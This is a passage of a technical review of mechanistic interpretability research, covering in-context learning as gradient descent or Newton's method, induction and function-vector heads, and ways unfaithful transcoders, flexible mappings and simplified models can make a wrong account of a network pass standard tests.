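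The trained weights also matched the constructed ones. After correcting for scale, the researchers could see the match by eye, and a layer with weights halfway between the two had the same loss as both. When the inputs were larger than in training, the trained layer and gradient descent got worse to the same degree.

Few constructions have such good evidence behind them, but a single linear attention layer can implement few other algorithms. *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression* (Fu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) cites a proof that a gradient step is a global minimum of the training loss for such a layer. The experiment shows that training finds this minimum, but not what a less constrained network would learn.

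Less restricted networks match gradient descent less closely. A single layer with softmax could not perform as well as a gradient step, although a second head could in principle cancel most of the error. Networks with two or five linear layers did better than the same number of steps of plain gradient descent. To match them, von Oswald and colleagues had to add a correction, called GD++, that shrinks each input along the directions in which the inputs vary most. For the five-layer network, they tuned ten numbers, a step size and a correction strength for each layer. The predictions then agreed almost perfectly, but averaging the trained and constructed weights raised the loss.

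The construction also assumes that each example's input and output share one token. When they were in separate tokens, a two-layer network performed like one step of gradient descent instead of two. The first layer seemed to copy each output to the position of its input instead of performing a gradient step.

### Least squares and faster methods

In *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?*, Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022) trained full transformers, with softmax and MLPs, on inputs of eight numbers. The predictions of a 16-layer network closely matched those of least squares, which chooses the weights with the smallest total squared error on the examples. When the outputs were noisy, the predictions matched those of ridge regression, which adds a penalty $\lambda|w|^2$ for large weights. The best-fitting $\lambda$ rose with the noise, as Bayesian statistics prescribes. One-layer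 networks came closest to a single gradient step, but still matched it poorly.

However, gradient descent that starts from zero and runs for long enough also ends at the least-squares solution, so we can't identify the network's method from its final predictions. Akyürek and colleagues also trained probes on the intermediate layers. They could read $\sum_i y_i x_i$ from about layer 7 and the estimated weights from about layer 12. Gradient descent and the direct formula for ridge regression both use $\sum_i y_i x_i$ to compute the weights, so this order fits either method.

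Fu and colleagues looked at how fast the predictions improve from layer to layer. They trained a 12-layer transformer on inputs of 20 numbers, then fitted a separate readout to each layer to see what the network would have answered at that point. They compared these answers with gradient descent and with an iterative version of Newton's method, which also uses information about how the gradient changes from place to place. Newton's method improves an estimate $M$ of the inverse of $S = \sum_i x_i x_i^\top$ and predicts with $w = M\sum_i y_i x_i$:

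$$M_{k+1} = 2M_k - M_k S M_k$$

If $M_0$ is the identity matrix times $\eta/N$, the first estimate matches one step of gradient descent, and each later iteration doubles the number of gradient steps that the estimate matches. Fu and colleagues used a slightly different starting point. Here are both methods applied to the prompt with two examples, where the right answer is 4.

| Gradient steps | Newton iterations | Prediction |
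|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 5.50 |
| 2 | 1 | 3.75 |
| 4 | 2 | 4.06 |
| 8 | 3 | 4.04 |
| 16 | 4 | 4.01 |

From layer 3 to layer 9, each layer of the trained network made about as much progress as three Newton iterations. To match this, gradient descent would have needed its total number of steps to grow about eightfold with each layer. The difference was even clearer when the inputs varied far more in some directions than in others. Gradient descent then needed about 2,000 steps, while the 12-layer network still matched 21 Newton iterations.

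This is good evidence that the network does not take one plain gradient step per layer. It is weaker evidence for Newton's method in particular, because BFGS, another fast method, matched the network similarly well. Fu and colleagues claim only that the network approximates some second-order method, meaning one that uses curvature information. They also proved that a transformer can carry out one iteration of Newton's method per layer. Each trained layer seems to do about three iterations, so training did not produce that construction.

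Both sides agree that deep networks do better than plain gradient descent, and they differ mainly over what to call the improvement. Like Newton's method, the correction in GD++ adjusts for how much the inputs vary in each direction, and Fu and colleagues later noted that a variant of gradient descent can mimic Newton's method by implicitly approximating the matrix inverse. *Linear Transformers are Versatile In-Context Learners* (2024) offers an explanation of why transformers without softmax resemble Newton's method. *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning* (2023) studies another intermediate case, in which the network rescales the directions before each step.

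### When the network memorises its training tasks

These experiments drew new hidden weights for every training prompt. Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, instead drew them from a fixed list and varied its length. With a short list, the best strategy in training is to remember the whole list and work out which entries fit the examples. The Bayesian estimate averages the remembered weights $w^{(j)}$, and gives each one a share proportional to

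$$\exp\left(-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_i (y_i - w^{(j)} \cdot x_i)^2\right)$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise in the outputs. Take inputs of one number, with only the slopes 1 and 3 on the list and a noise variance of 0.25. If a prompt comes from a line with slope 5 and contains the example (1, 5), this method predicts a slope of almost exactly 3, and more examples of the same kind won't change that. Ridge regression estimates 4 from one such example and 4.9 from ten.

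Networks trained on up to about 64 tasks behaved like the Bayesian estimate and did poorly on new tasks. As the number of training tasks grew, they moved towards ridge regression. With fewer than about 16,000 tasks, more training made the networks rely more on the training tasks. With more than about 33,000, it brought them closer to ridge regression, even though memorising the training tasks would still have given a lower training loss. A smaller network made this switch with fewer tasks, between about 2,000 and 4,000. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) describes the same two strategies, memorising and generalising, in three settings.

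Networks trained on short lists of tasks give answers that depend on which tasks they saw in training, so no account that uses only the examples in the prompt can describe them. Whether the gradient-descent account fits a network can therefore depend on its training data, even when the architecture is the same. Raventós and colleagues compared predictions and did not look for the mechanism, so their results don't show how the networks trained on long lists arrive at ridge regression.

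### Do language models do the same?

*Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?* (Dai, Sun and colleagues, 2022) extended the idea to language models. It pointed out that attention resembles gradient descent in mathematical form, and reported that in-context learning behaves much like fine-tuning (training the model further on the examples).

Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023) first objected in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?* that the small networks had trained only on prompts full of regression examples. Language models train on ordinary text, so even perfect evidence from the small networks would show only that some transformers learn from prompts by gradient descent.

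Shen and colleagues' objections to the weights are less convincing. In the construction, more than 99.99% of the entries in the query and key matrices are zero, while the matrices in the language model LLaMA-7B are much less sparse. But rotating the coordinates of the activations would fill in the zeros without changing the computation. Shen and colleagues also ask how a model would compute the factor $\eta/N$, which depends on the number of examples. Fu and colleagues, whose construction has a similar factor, note that a transformer can compute the number of examples.

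The order of the examples is a better test. Gradient descent on all the examples at once adds up their contributions, so their order makes no difference. Shen and colleagues prompted LLaMA-7B with eight labelled news items in ten different orders. Its output probabilities varied much more than they did after fine-tuning on the same examples in different orders. GPT-J and Qwen-7B showed the same difference.

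This rules out an exact match with gradient descent on all the examples at once. But language models process text from left to right, and the construction of Akyürek and colleagues updates its estimate one example at a time, so the order matters. In the prompt with two examples, a step size of ½ gives a prediction of 4 in the order given and 4.75 in the reverse order.

Shen and colleagues included fine-tuning methods that depend on the order of the examples, and LLaMA was still considerably more sensitive to order. However, they fine-tuned for up to 200 passes through the examples, and order mattered less as training went on. A model that updated an estimate as it read would see each example once or a few times, so a single pass of gradient descent would be a fairer comparison.

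They also compared the ten most likely next tokens, which overlapped less between in-context learning and fine-tuning than between two prompts with the examples in different orders. But most pairs of models fine-tuned with different step sizes or for different lengths of time also had little overlap. A low overlap therefore doesn't rule out that in-context learning is gradient descent.

The accuracy results are more informative. LLaMA classified 42% of the news items correctly after fine-tuning on eight examples, and 69% after 512. With the same few examples, in-context learning generally did better than fine-tuning. Shen and colleagues suggest that the model recognises a task it has already learned, which resembles what the regression networks trained on short lists of tasks did.

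This evidence counts against the claim that in-context learning is equivalent to fine-tuning the language model. Von Oswald and colleagues had instead proposed that in-context learning is gradient descent on a much smaller model inside the activations. Shen and colleagues tried to approximate this by fine-tuning one matrix in a single layer, and the results again differed from in-context learning. They acknowledge that they could not search every part of the network for the smaller model.

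### An equivalence that always holds

A more recent result seems to support the gradient-descent account. *Learning without training* (2025) shows that adding examples to a prompt has the same effect on a transformer block as changing the weights of its MLP. The core of the argument is short. Let $a$ be the MLP's input without the examples, $a + \delta$ its input with them, and $W$ its first weight matrix. Then

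$$W(a + \delta) = \left(W + \frac{W\delta\, a^\top}{|a|^2}\right)a$$

The term added to $W$ is the implied change in the weights. The identity holds for any $\delta$, so we can't use it to determine which algorithm training produced. The theorem that every MLP is a sum over its stored facts has the same limitation. The change also depends on $a$, and so on the new input, whereas gradient descent would produce one set of weights for every input. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (2025) extends the result to more realistic blocks and leaves models trained on language to future work.

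In May 2026, a review of open problems, *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), still called the idea of one gradient step per layer a "still-debated hypothesis".

### Heads that copy and heads that carry the task

Another line of research starts from the parts of language models, such as the induction heads that also appear in GPT-2's indirect-object circuit. An induction head works together with a head in an earlier layer. Suppose a prompt contains "Zorb Plin" and later "Zorb" again:

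1. The earlier head copies information about each token to the position after it, so the position of "Plin" also records that "Zorb" came before.
2. At the second "Zorb", the induction head looks for a position that records "Zorb" as the previous token, finds "Plin", and raises its score.

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) argues that induction heads play a major role in in-context learning generally, including in large models. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025), Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues studied how these heads form in a minimal two-layer network. Just three directions in the network's weight space accounted for their appearance, and the time they took to form grew with the square of the prompt's length.

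Induction and gradient descent are compatible. Suppose each token has its own vector of length 1, perpendicular to all the others. Let $x$ be the current token, $x_i$ a token in the prompt, and $y_i$ the token after $x_i$. The dot product $x_i \cdot x$ is 1 if the two tokens are the same and 0 otherwise, so $\sum_i y_i (x_i \cdot x)$ adds up the tokens that followed earlier occurrences of the current token. For this reason, Von Oswald and colleagues suggest that induction heads may be a special case of in-context gradient descent.

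But copying can't explain how a model gives the opposite of a word when the answer appears nowhere in the prompt. *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023) describes attention heads that carry information about the task. Researchers find these heads in three steps.

1. They run the model on many prompts that demonstrate a task correctly and average each head's output.
2. They shuffle the answers in the examples, so that the prompt no longer demonstrates the task.
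3. They insert one head's average output into the model's run on the shuffled prompt and measure how much more likely the right answer becomes.

The function vector is the sum of the average outputs of the best attention heads. Adding the vector for antonyms to a model's activations can make it produce an antonym with no examples in the prompt. In GPT-J, most of these heads attend to the answers in the examples, as an induction head might, but several do not behave like induction heads on repeated random text.

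### Which heads matter

Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared induction heads and function-vector heads in 12 language models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They replaced the outputs of up to 20% of the heads with averages and tested the models on 19 tasks with ten examples each. Accuracy fell more when they replaced the outputs of function-vector heads than those of induction heads, and the difference grew with model size.

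Few heads ranked among both the strongest induction heads and the strongest function-vector heads, but heads that scored high on one measure tended to score fairly high on the other. Yin and Steinhardt therefore repeated the test, but left the strongest function-vector heads in place when they removed induction heads. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing these induction heads lowered accuracy about as little as removing random heads. Removing function-vector heads that were not strong induction heads still lowered accuracy considerably.

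Earlier researchers had reached the opposite conclusion partly because they used a different measure. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* measures how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. By that measure, induction heads mattered more in most of the models Yin and Steinhardt tested. Predicting better late in a text and learning a task from ten examples seem to be different abilities, although researchers had called both "in-context learning".

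The comparison somewhat favours function-vector heads, because researchers select them by their effect on answers to prompts with examples, then measure accuracy on the same kind of prompt. They select induction heads by how the heads attend to repeated random text. Yin and Steinhardt used different tasks for selection and testing, which reduces this bias but doesn't remove it.

Yin and Steinhardt also tracked both kinds of head through the training of seven Pythia models. Induction heads appeared after about 1,000 of the 143,000 training steps and function-vector heads after about 16,000. Many function-vector heads had first behaved like induction heads, while no heads changed in the other direction. They suggest that induction helps models learn the more complex function-vector mechanism. Removing induction heads during training would test this.

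*How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) found the same division in an ordinary model, one that gained layers during training, and one that runs the same layers repeatedly. The last two relied more on induction heads than the ordinary model did. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) tested copying in small models. Removing the strongest induction head clearly reduced copying in three of them but had a weak or statistically insignificant effect in the GPT-2 family. Removing the MLP in the same layer harmed copying at least as much, so attention heads are only part of the mechanism.

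Function-vector heads also differ from one another. *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* (2026) divides them into "writers", which promote the demonstrated rule, and "cancellers", which work against it, so removing both at once measures only their net effect. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) studied prompts in which every sum is one too high, such as 1 + 1 = 3, and found heads that together write "add one" into the activations, each contributing a different piece. The paper calls this function induction because the circuit resembles that of an induction head but passes on a function instead of copying a token.

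These experiments show where a language model stores information about the task, but not how it infers the task from the examples. Function-vector heads could recognise a familiar task, or they could combine the examples in something like a gradient step. In the formula for one gradient step, each example adds a term that does not depend on the other examples. *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up* (2026) introduces a way to extract a function vector from a single prompt and split it into contributions from each example, so researchers can check whether the contributions add up in this way.

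## Can a wrong account pass the tests?

A wrong account of a network can pass many of the tests researchers use. The tool used to make the network readable may add a mechanism that the network doesn't have, several conflicting accounts may fit equally well, or the rule for matching an account to a network may be so flexible that almost any account would fit.

### Transcoders can invent a mechanism

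A transcoder is trained to reproduce a layer's output using features that are easier to interpret than neurons, but this training does not force it to compute that output in the same steps as the layer. Olah built a small example in which the transcoder uses different steps.

The true layer uses two ReLU neurons per input number to compute its absolute value. Most inputs are zero, and the rest lie between −1 and 1. A transcoder trained on such data learned almost exactly the layer's method. Olah then included one point, $p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, \ldots)$, in 5% of the examples. The transcoder now learned an extra feature that recognises $p$ and outputs $p$, although the layer treats this point like any other.

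A feature of this kind could compute

$$\text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 + x_3 - 2)$$

and send the result to the first three outputs. It gives the right answer on $p$ and stays at zero whenever at most two of the three numbers are active. Sparsity pressure makes it worthwhile, because training penalises the transcoder for active features. The layer's own method needs three features on $p$, and the new one does the job alone. The saving grows with the strength of the penalty and with how often $p$ appears, and Olah found that the product of the two controlled whether such features formed.

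A small change to the input exposes the difference. If the first number drops from 1 to 0.9, the layer returns (0.9, 1, 1), but this feature alone would return (0.9, 0.9, 0.9). The Jacobian, a table of how much each output changes with each input, records such differences. For the first three numbers at $p$, the two tables are

$$J_{\text{layer}} = \begin{pmatrix}1&0&0\\0&1&0\\0&0&1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad J_{\text{feature}} = \begin{pmatrix}1&1&1\\1&1&1\\1&1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

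Olah therefore added a penalty for the difference between the layer's Jacobian and the transcoder's. Comparing the full Jacobians for every input would take a lot of computation, so the penalty compares their effects on random directions, which gives the same result on average. This Jacobian matching removed the feature for $p$, but the features for the three separate numbers stayed slightly distorted.

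The Jacobian is a sensible thing to match because it depends on how the active neurons connect inputs to outputs, and rescaling or reordering the neurons doesn't change it. But a transcoder can learn to match it using features with small activations and steep slopes, which a penalty on the size of activations does little to discourage. At $x = 1$, for example, $\text{ReLU}(100x - 99.9)$ is only 0.1, but its slope is 100. Olah reduced this problem with a penalty closer to counting active features.

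A perfect match may not be desirable. If a layer spreads one feature over ten neurons that also represent other features, its Jacobian includes interference that a readable account should leave out. Olah describes all these results as preliminary.

### Cross-layer transcoders can skip a step

An ordinary transcoder has to reproduce each layer's output separately, which limits how far its method can differ from the model's. In a cross-layer transcoder, the type Anthropic's researchers used for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a feature that reads from one layer can also write to the outputs of all later layers.

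*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* tests what this freedom does on a hand-written network. The network computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d) from inputs of 1 or −1, in two layers:

$$e = \text{ReLU}(a-b-1), \quad f = \text{ReLU}(b-a-1), \quad g = \text{ReLU}(c-d-1), \quad h = \text{ReLU}(d-c-1)$$

$$i = \text{ReLU}(e + f + g + h - 1)$$

One of $e$ and $f$ is 1 if $a$ and $b$ differ, and one of $g$ and $h$ is 1 if $c$ and $d$ differ. The last neuron is active only if both pairs differ.

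The cross-layer transcoder reproduced both layers perfectly without activating any features in the second. Its first-layer features worked as a lookup table, with four features for the four inputs where the answer is true and four more for cases where an XOR fails. According to this account, the answer comes straight from the inputs, but in the real network, cutting the connection between the two layers destroys the answer.

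The sparsity penalty encourages computing a result early and writing it to many layers. In one common version, the penalty on an active feature depends on the length of the vector formed by joining all its output weights. A feature that writes to four layers with strength 1 therefore adds $\sqrt{4} = 2$ to the penalty, while four separate features, each writing to one layer with strength 1, add 4.

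Language models show signs of the same tendency. In GPT-2 small, the cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active features in the first layer as in later ones, while ordinary transcoders had similar numbers throughout. For Gemma-2-2B, the researchers compared both tools on the word "sell" in a standard software licence that the model had memorised. The cross-layer transcoder suggested pure memorisation. Ordinary transcoders also showed general features for lists of present-tense verbs, and steering against these features made the model write "selling" instead. This partly supports the account from the ordinary transcoders, but the model's true mechanism is unknown, so that account may include a step the model doesn't take.

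In the discussion of this work, one reader asked for inputs on which the transcoder and the network give different outputs, since an unfaithful circuit matters mainly if it leads to wrong predictions. Such inputs can be hard to find. Four neurons can solve the XOR task in one step by computing

$$\text{ReLU}(\pm(a-b) \pm (c-d) - 3)$$

for the four choices of signs and adding the results. This one-step network agrees with the two-step network on all 16 inputs, and also on every fractional input between −1 and 1. They differ further out. On (2, −1, 0, 0), the two-step network returns 1 and the one-step network returns 0.

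Another reader asked whether a missing step matters if a single layer can solve the task perfectly. The researchers replied that the transcoder is meant to show how the original model solved it. They also proposed penalizing a feature separately for each layer it writes to. One commenter had already tried this on Qwen 3 and saw little difference in how the active features were distributed across layers.

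Checking the outputs of the whole imitation gives limited reassurance. When researchers trace a single prompt, the imitation is guaranteed to match the model exactly because, as Shi and colleagues explain, added error terms make up for whatever the transcoders miss, so the match doesn't test the imitation. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reports that when cross-layer transcoders fully replaced a model's MLPs, the most likely next token matched the original model's on only about half of the prompts.

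Accuracy at each layer isn't enough either. In *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026), leaving out one term of the training loss kept activation error very low but made the outputs diverge more when transcoders replaced layers of the model. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) argues that this type of explanation first of all explains the substitute.

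### Splitting the model's own weights

Parameter decomposition splits up the network's weights, so it doesn't need a substitute layer. Apollo Research reports that the first method of this kind largely recovered the mechanisms of toy networks, but needed a lot of tuning and mixed some mechanisms together.

Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, made the approach cheaper by writing each weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces:

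$$W \approx \sum_c u_c v_c^\top$$

Each piece reads from one direction, $v_c$, and writes to another, $u_c$. There can be more pieces than the matrix has rows or columns, so the method can in principle separate computations in superposition. Training pushes the pieces to add up to the original weights, with as few as possible needed on any one input. Removing any combination of the unneeded pieces, wholly or partly, must also leave the output unchanged.

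That last requirement is stricter than a test that removes all the unneeded pieces at once. Suppose one piece adds 5 to an output and another subtracts 5. Removing both leaves the output unchanged, but removing only one changes it, so both count as needed. The requirement should also make it harder to invent a feature like the one for Olah's repeated point. The layer's weights contain no such feature, so other pieces would have to cancel it in the sum, and removing those pieces would expose it.

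The method recovered the expected mechanisms in several toy models. The result for one of them, the 100-function model, is less reassuring because that network's low loss turned out to depend on the mixing matrix.

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, extended the approach to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. Besides removing unneeded pieces at random, they searched during training for the removals that would do the most damage. The final decomposition used about 10,000 pieces, and the model needed an average of 205 of them for each token. The table compares the loss of the original model with that of the decomposed one. The last column shows how much of the original training would have produced a model with the same loss.

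| Weights used | Loss | Equivalent share of training |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.71 | 100% |
| All pieces | 2.72 | 82% |
| Unneeded pieces weakened at random | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only the needed pieces | 2.94 | 12% |

Together, the pieces nearly add up to the original model, but those marked as needed on a given input leave out a good deal. The decomposition also fails the hardest version of its test, which searches for harmful removals. The divergence from the original predictions was 0.83 after 20 search steps and 25 after 160. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete robustness to such a search is not necessarily desirable.

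They also compared their method with transcoders. When they trained each method in its usual way, theirs had a lower loss for the same number of active parts. This advantage disappeared when they trained and tested both methods on the same range of objectives, although their method's performance depended less on the training objective.

The harmful removals seemed important for identifying which pieces the model uses, and a summary of the work says this casts some doubt on subnetworks that other methods find. *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* raises a similar doubt about the unusually easy-to-read circuits from transformers trained to have few nonzero weights.

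### How many accounts can fit one network

The usual tests may not single out one account, even without a substitute layer. Méloux and colleagues used an XOR network with two hidden layers of three neurons each, which was small enough for them to count the explanations that passed.

The researchers searched for circuits, meaning parts of the network that still compute XOR when everything else is removed, and found 85. They then tried to label each neuron in a circuit with a logic gate, such as AND or OR, so that every label followed correctly from the ones before it. Each circuit allowed 536 complete labellings on average.

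Many different accounts can pass the tests because a neuron's activation usually takes more than two values. Suppose a neuron outputs 0 when both inputs are off, 1 when one is on and 2 when both are on. If we count the neuron as on when its output is above a cutoff, it computes OR with a cutoff between 0 and 1, and AND with a cutoff between 1 and 2. The rest of the network rules out some of these labels, but if other neurons already distinguish the three cases, both labels can pass.

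Méloux and colleagues also started from their two rival algorithms for XOR and looked for ways to map them onto groups of neurons. They found 159 mappings that passed every interchange intervention.

As the width of the two hidden layers rose from two neurons to five, the median number of labelled circuits rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect mappings rose from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one labelled circuit, and fewer than 2% had exactly one mapping.

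These counts exaggerate the disagreement somewhat, because the same algorithm in two places counts as two explanations. The networks also had much more capacity than XOR requires. When Méloux and colleagues trained one network on several logic gates at once, the number of explanations fell, at least up to four gates. A language model that has to use its neurons for many tasks may therefore have fewer rival explanations. But size alone does not remove the problem. A larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones had 3,209 working circuits in its last few layers, which have only three neurons each before the output.

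Preferring the simplest account doesn't solve the problem either. In experiments by Méloux and colleagues, this preference did not narrow the candidates to one. They also ask whether one additional neuron is a good reason to reject an entirely different algorithm.

### When the mapping does the work

Researchers usually train the mapping between an algorithm's steps and a network's activations. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if the mapping can be any reversible function, every algorithm for a task fits every network that solves it. The proof assumes, among other things, that each layer's activations still distinguish all the inputs and that each possible output results from some setting of those activations.

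Under these conditions, a mapping can act as a lookup table. The input can be identified from the activations, so the mapping can assign them whatever values the algorithm's variables should have for that input. After a swap, it can convert the new values back into activations that make the network produce the algorithm's answer. The mapping then contains the algorithm's steps, and the network only has to preserve the input and produce an output.

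In practice, such mappings fitted even networks that could not do the task. On the task of comparing two pairs of objects, a flexible mapping made a small network with random weights agree with the algorithm after more than 80% of swaps, compared with about 50% for guessing.

Sutter and colleagues also tried the indirect-object task on Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters. Their algorithm records the order of the two names and uses it to choose the answer. In models with random weights, flexible mappings reached almost perfect scores at every size. In the largest model, an eight-layer mapping did so throughout training, although the model only began to learn the task after about 3,000 steps.

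Linear mappings, which can rotate the activations but not bend them, gave more believable results. They came close to a perfect score only in the fully trained model, and their scores rose roughly in line with its performance. Still, they sometimes exceeded the model's own accuracy, so even a linear mapping may learn part of the task.

Restricting the mapping to linear functions is therefore a reasonable first reply. The philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle raised a similar problem long before these experiments. They argued that if we can freely match physical states to computational states, the claim that a system carries out a particular computation becomes trivial. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) answers that such a claim makes sense only relative to a set of allowed mappings. The practical reason it gives for choosing linear mappings is that later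 parts of a network can easily use information encoded linearly.

The restriction would miss a mechanism that stores its variables in another form. Some small recurrent networks that repeat a list of symbols, for example, store each symbol as the direction of a vector and its position in the list as the vector's length. According to the 2025 paper, no such nonlinear variable was known in a language model trained on ordinary text.

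Linear mappings can go wrong too. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, describe a language model with one extra neuron that records the gender of a sentence's subject but has no connections to later layers. Elsewhere in the same layer, a direction controls whether the next verb is singular or plural. Suppose the two values are as follows:

| Sentence | Unused gender neuron | Verb direction | Next word |
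|---|---|---|---|
| "The man next to the counter" | −2 | −1 | is |
| "The woman next to the counter" | 2 | −1 | is |
| The first sentence after the swap | 0 | 1 | are |

The swap uses a direction halfway between the two axes. The sentences differ by 4 in the gender neuron, so copying the second sentence's value along this diagonal moves the first sentence by 2 on each axis. That changes the verb to "are", as if the subject's gender controlled it, although the gender neuron affects nothing.

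The model's ordinary outputs would show that this rule is wrong, since the model still writes "is" after "the woman". But a mapping could, in the same way, support a false account of how the model computes a rule that it does follow. Sutter and colleagues report that a standard search with linear mappings found features of this type in pretrained models, for both grammatical agreement and two-digit addition.

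Researchers disagree about how much this matters. Makelov and colleagues warned in 2023 that a swap can succeed through a normally dormant pathway, which they called an interpretability illusion. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, answered that even intuitive and desirable explanations can count as illusions under that definition, and that the examples found in practice came from the way Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their mappings. A feature that works through an unusual pathway may be good enough for controlling a model, but it is weaker evidence about what the model does when nobody intervenes.

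### Accounts that fail on new data

Testing on unusual inputs can expose errors that earlier tests missed. For example, when Sutter and colleagues tested a flexible mapping on names it had not seen in training, it scored low.

In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) examined this problem for a common way of interpreting networks, which is to keep only the strongest patterns in the activations. They trained two-layer transformers on sequences of nested brackets, such as "( [ ] )", with 20 bracket types and up to ten levels of nesting. The networks had to choose the right closing bracket when the matching opening bracket was at least ten positions back.

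To get a simpler description, the researchers reduced the vectors that determine attention in the second layer to four dimensions. On familiar arrangements of brackets, the simplified network made nearly the same predictions as the original. On new arrangements, the original was still almost always right, but the simplified network often gave different answers. Anyone relying on the simplified network would have underestimated how well the original generalises.

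Another simplification had the opposite effect. The researchers made the second layer attend only to the position with the highest score. This version also matched the original on new arrangements, but it failed a second test on unfamiliar data. It did slightly better than the original when nesting was deeper than in training, so it would have hidden some of the original's mistakes.

The first simplification probably went wrong because it kept only coarse information. For example, it captured whether a bracket's depth was odd or even, which is often enough for easy inputs but not for harder ones. The finer information accounted for little of the variation in the activations, so a method that keeps the strongest patterns discards it first.

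Friedman and colleagues found similar gaps in four-layer networks trained to predict the next character of Java code. The simplified versions matched the originals less well on JavaScript, PHP and Go, though deeper nesting in Java made no clear difference. The largest gap came from simplifying an apparent induction head, which left 75% of predictions unchanged for repeated words in Java and as few as 61% in the other languages. The models were small. The researchers also simplified only one part at a time, and simplifying a whole circuit could make the match worse.

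Testing on new inputs does not always distinguish two accounts. The one-step and two-step XOR networks give the same outputs on infinitely many inputs outside the original 16, so a tester has to know where the accounts differ.

### When several accounts are acceptable

Another reply is to accept more than one account. Physicists can describe the same motion with Lagrangian or Hamiltonian mechanics, which use different quantities but make the same predictions. Méloux and colleagues give this example and suggest that people who only want to predict or control a network may not need a unique explanation.

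This works well for accounts at different levels of detail. "The network adds angles" and "these neurons compute shifted waves" can both be true of a network for modular addition, and the second adds detail to the first. It helps less with the XOR networks, because Méloux and colleagues deliberately compared explanations of the same behaviour at the same level. An account in which a neuron's OR value determines the answer and one in which the same neuron's AND value does imply different effects from intervening on that neuron.

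Méloux and colleagues also suggest stricter criteria, such as requiring a justification for every part of the network that an account leaves out, or combining several kinds of evidence. Neither guarantees a unique answer, but a false account would have to pass more tests with different weaknesses.

### Tests that an account could fail

A test is informative only if a false account would probably fail it. Researchers can make a false account more likely to fail by fixing the prediction in advance, including the mapping from the algorithm to the activations. They can fit the mapping on one set of inputs, freeze it, and predict what should happen on inputs of a different kind. If they can adjust the mapping after seeing the results, the adjustment could produce a good score even if the account is false.

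A test should also compare the account with a rival that predicts a different result. In Olah's example, "the layer recognises $p$" and "the layer handles each number separately" both predict the right output at $p$, so testing there can't distinguish them. They predict different outputs at (0.9, 1, 1), where the layer's actual output rules out the first. For the memorised licence, a useful test would need a change to the model that affects the output "sell" if the general verb features contribute to it, but not otherwise.

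Finally, the same test needs to be run on a control network that lacks the proposed mechanism. Random weights are convenient, and they were enough to show that flexible mappings could fit almost anything. But a random network usually fails the task, so a trained or hand-written network that succeeds by another method is a stricter control. For card shuffles, interventions that seemed to support the coset account gave results in the same direction on a network that could not fit that account.

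The two XOR networks could serve this purpose for tools that trace intermediate steps. A reliable tool should find a separate step comparing a with b in the two-step network but not in the one-step network. The cross-layer transcoder fails to find this step in the two-step network.
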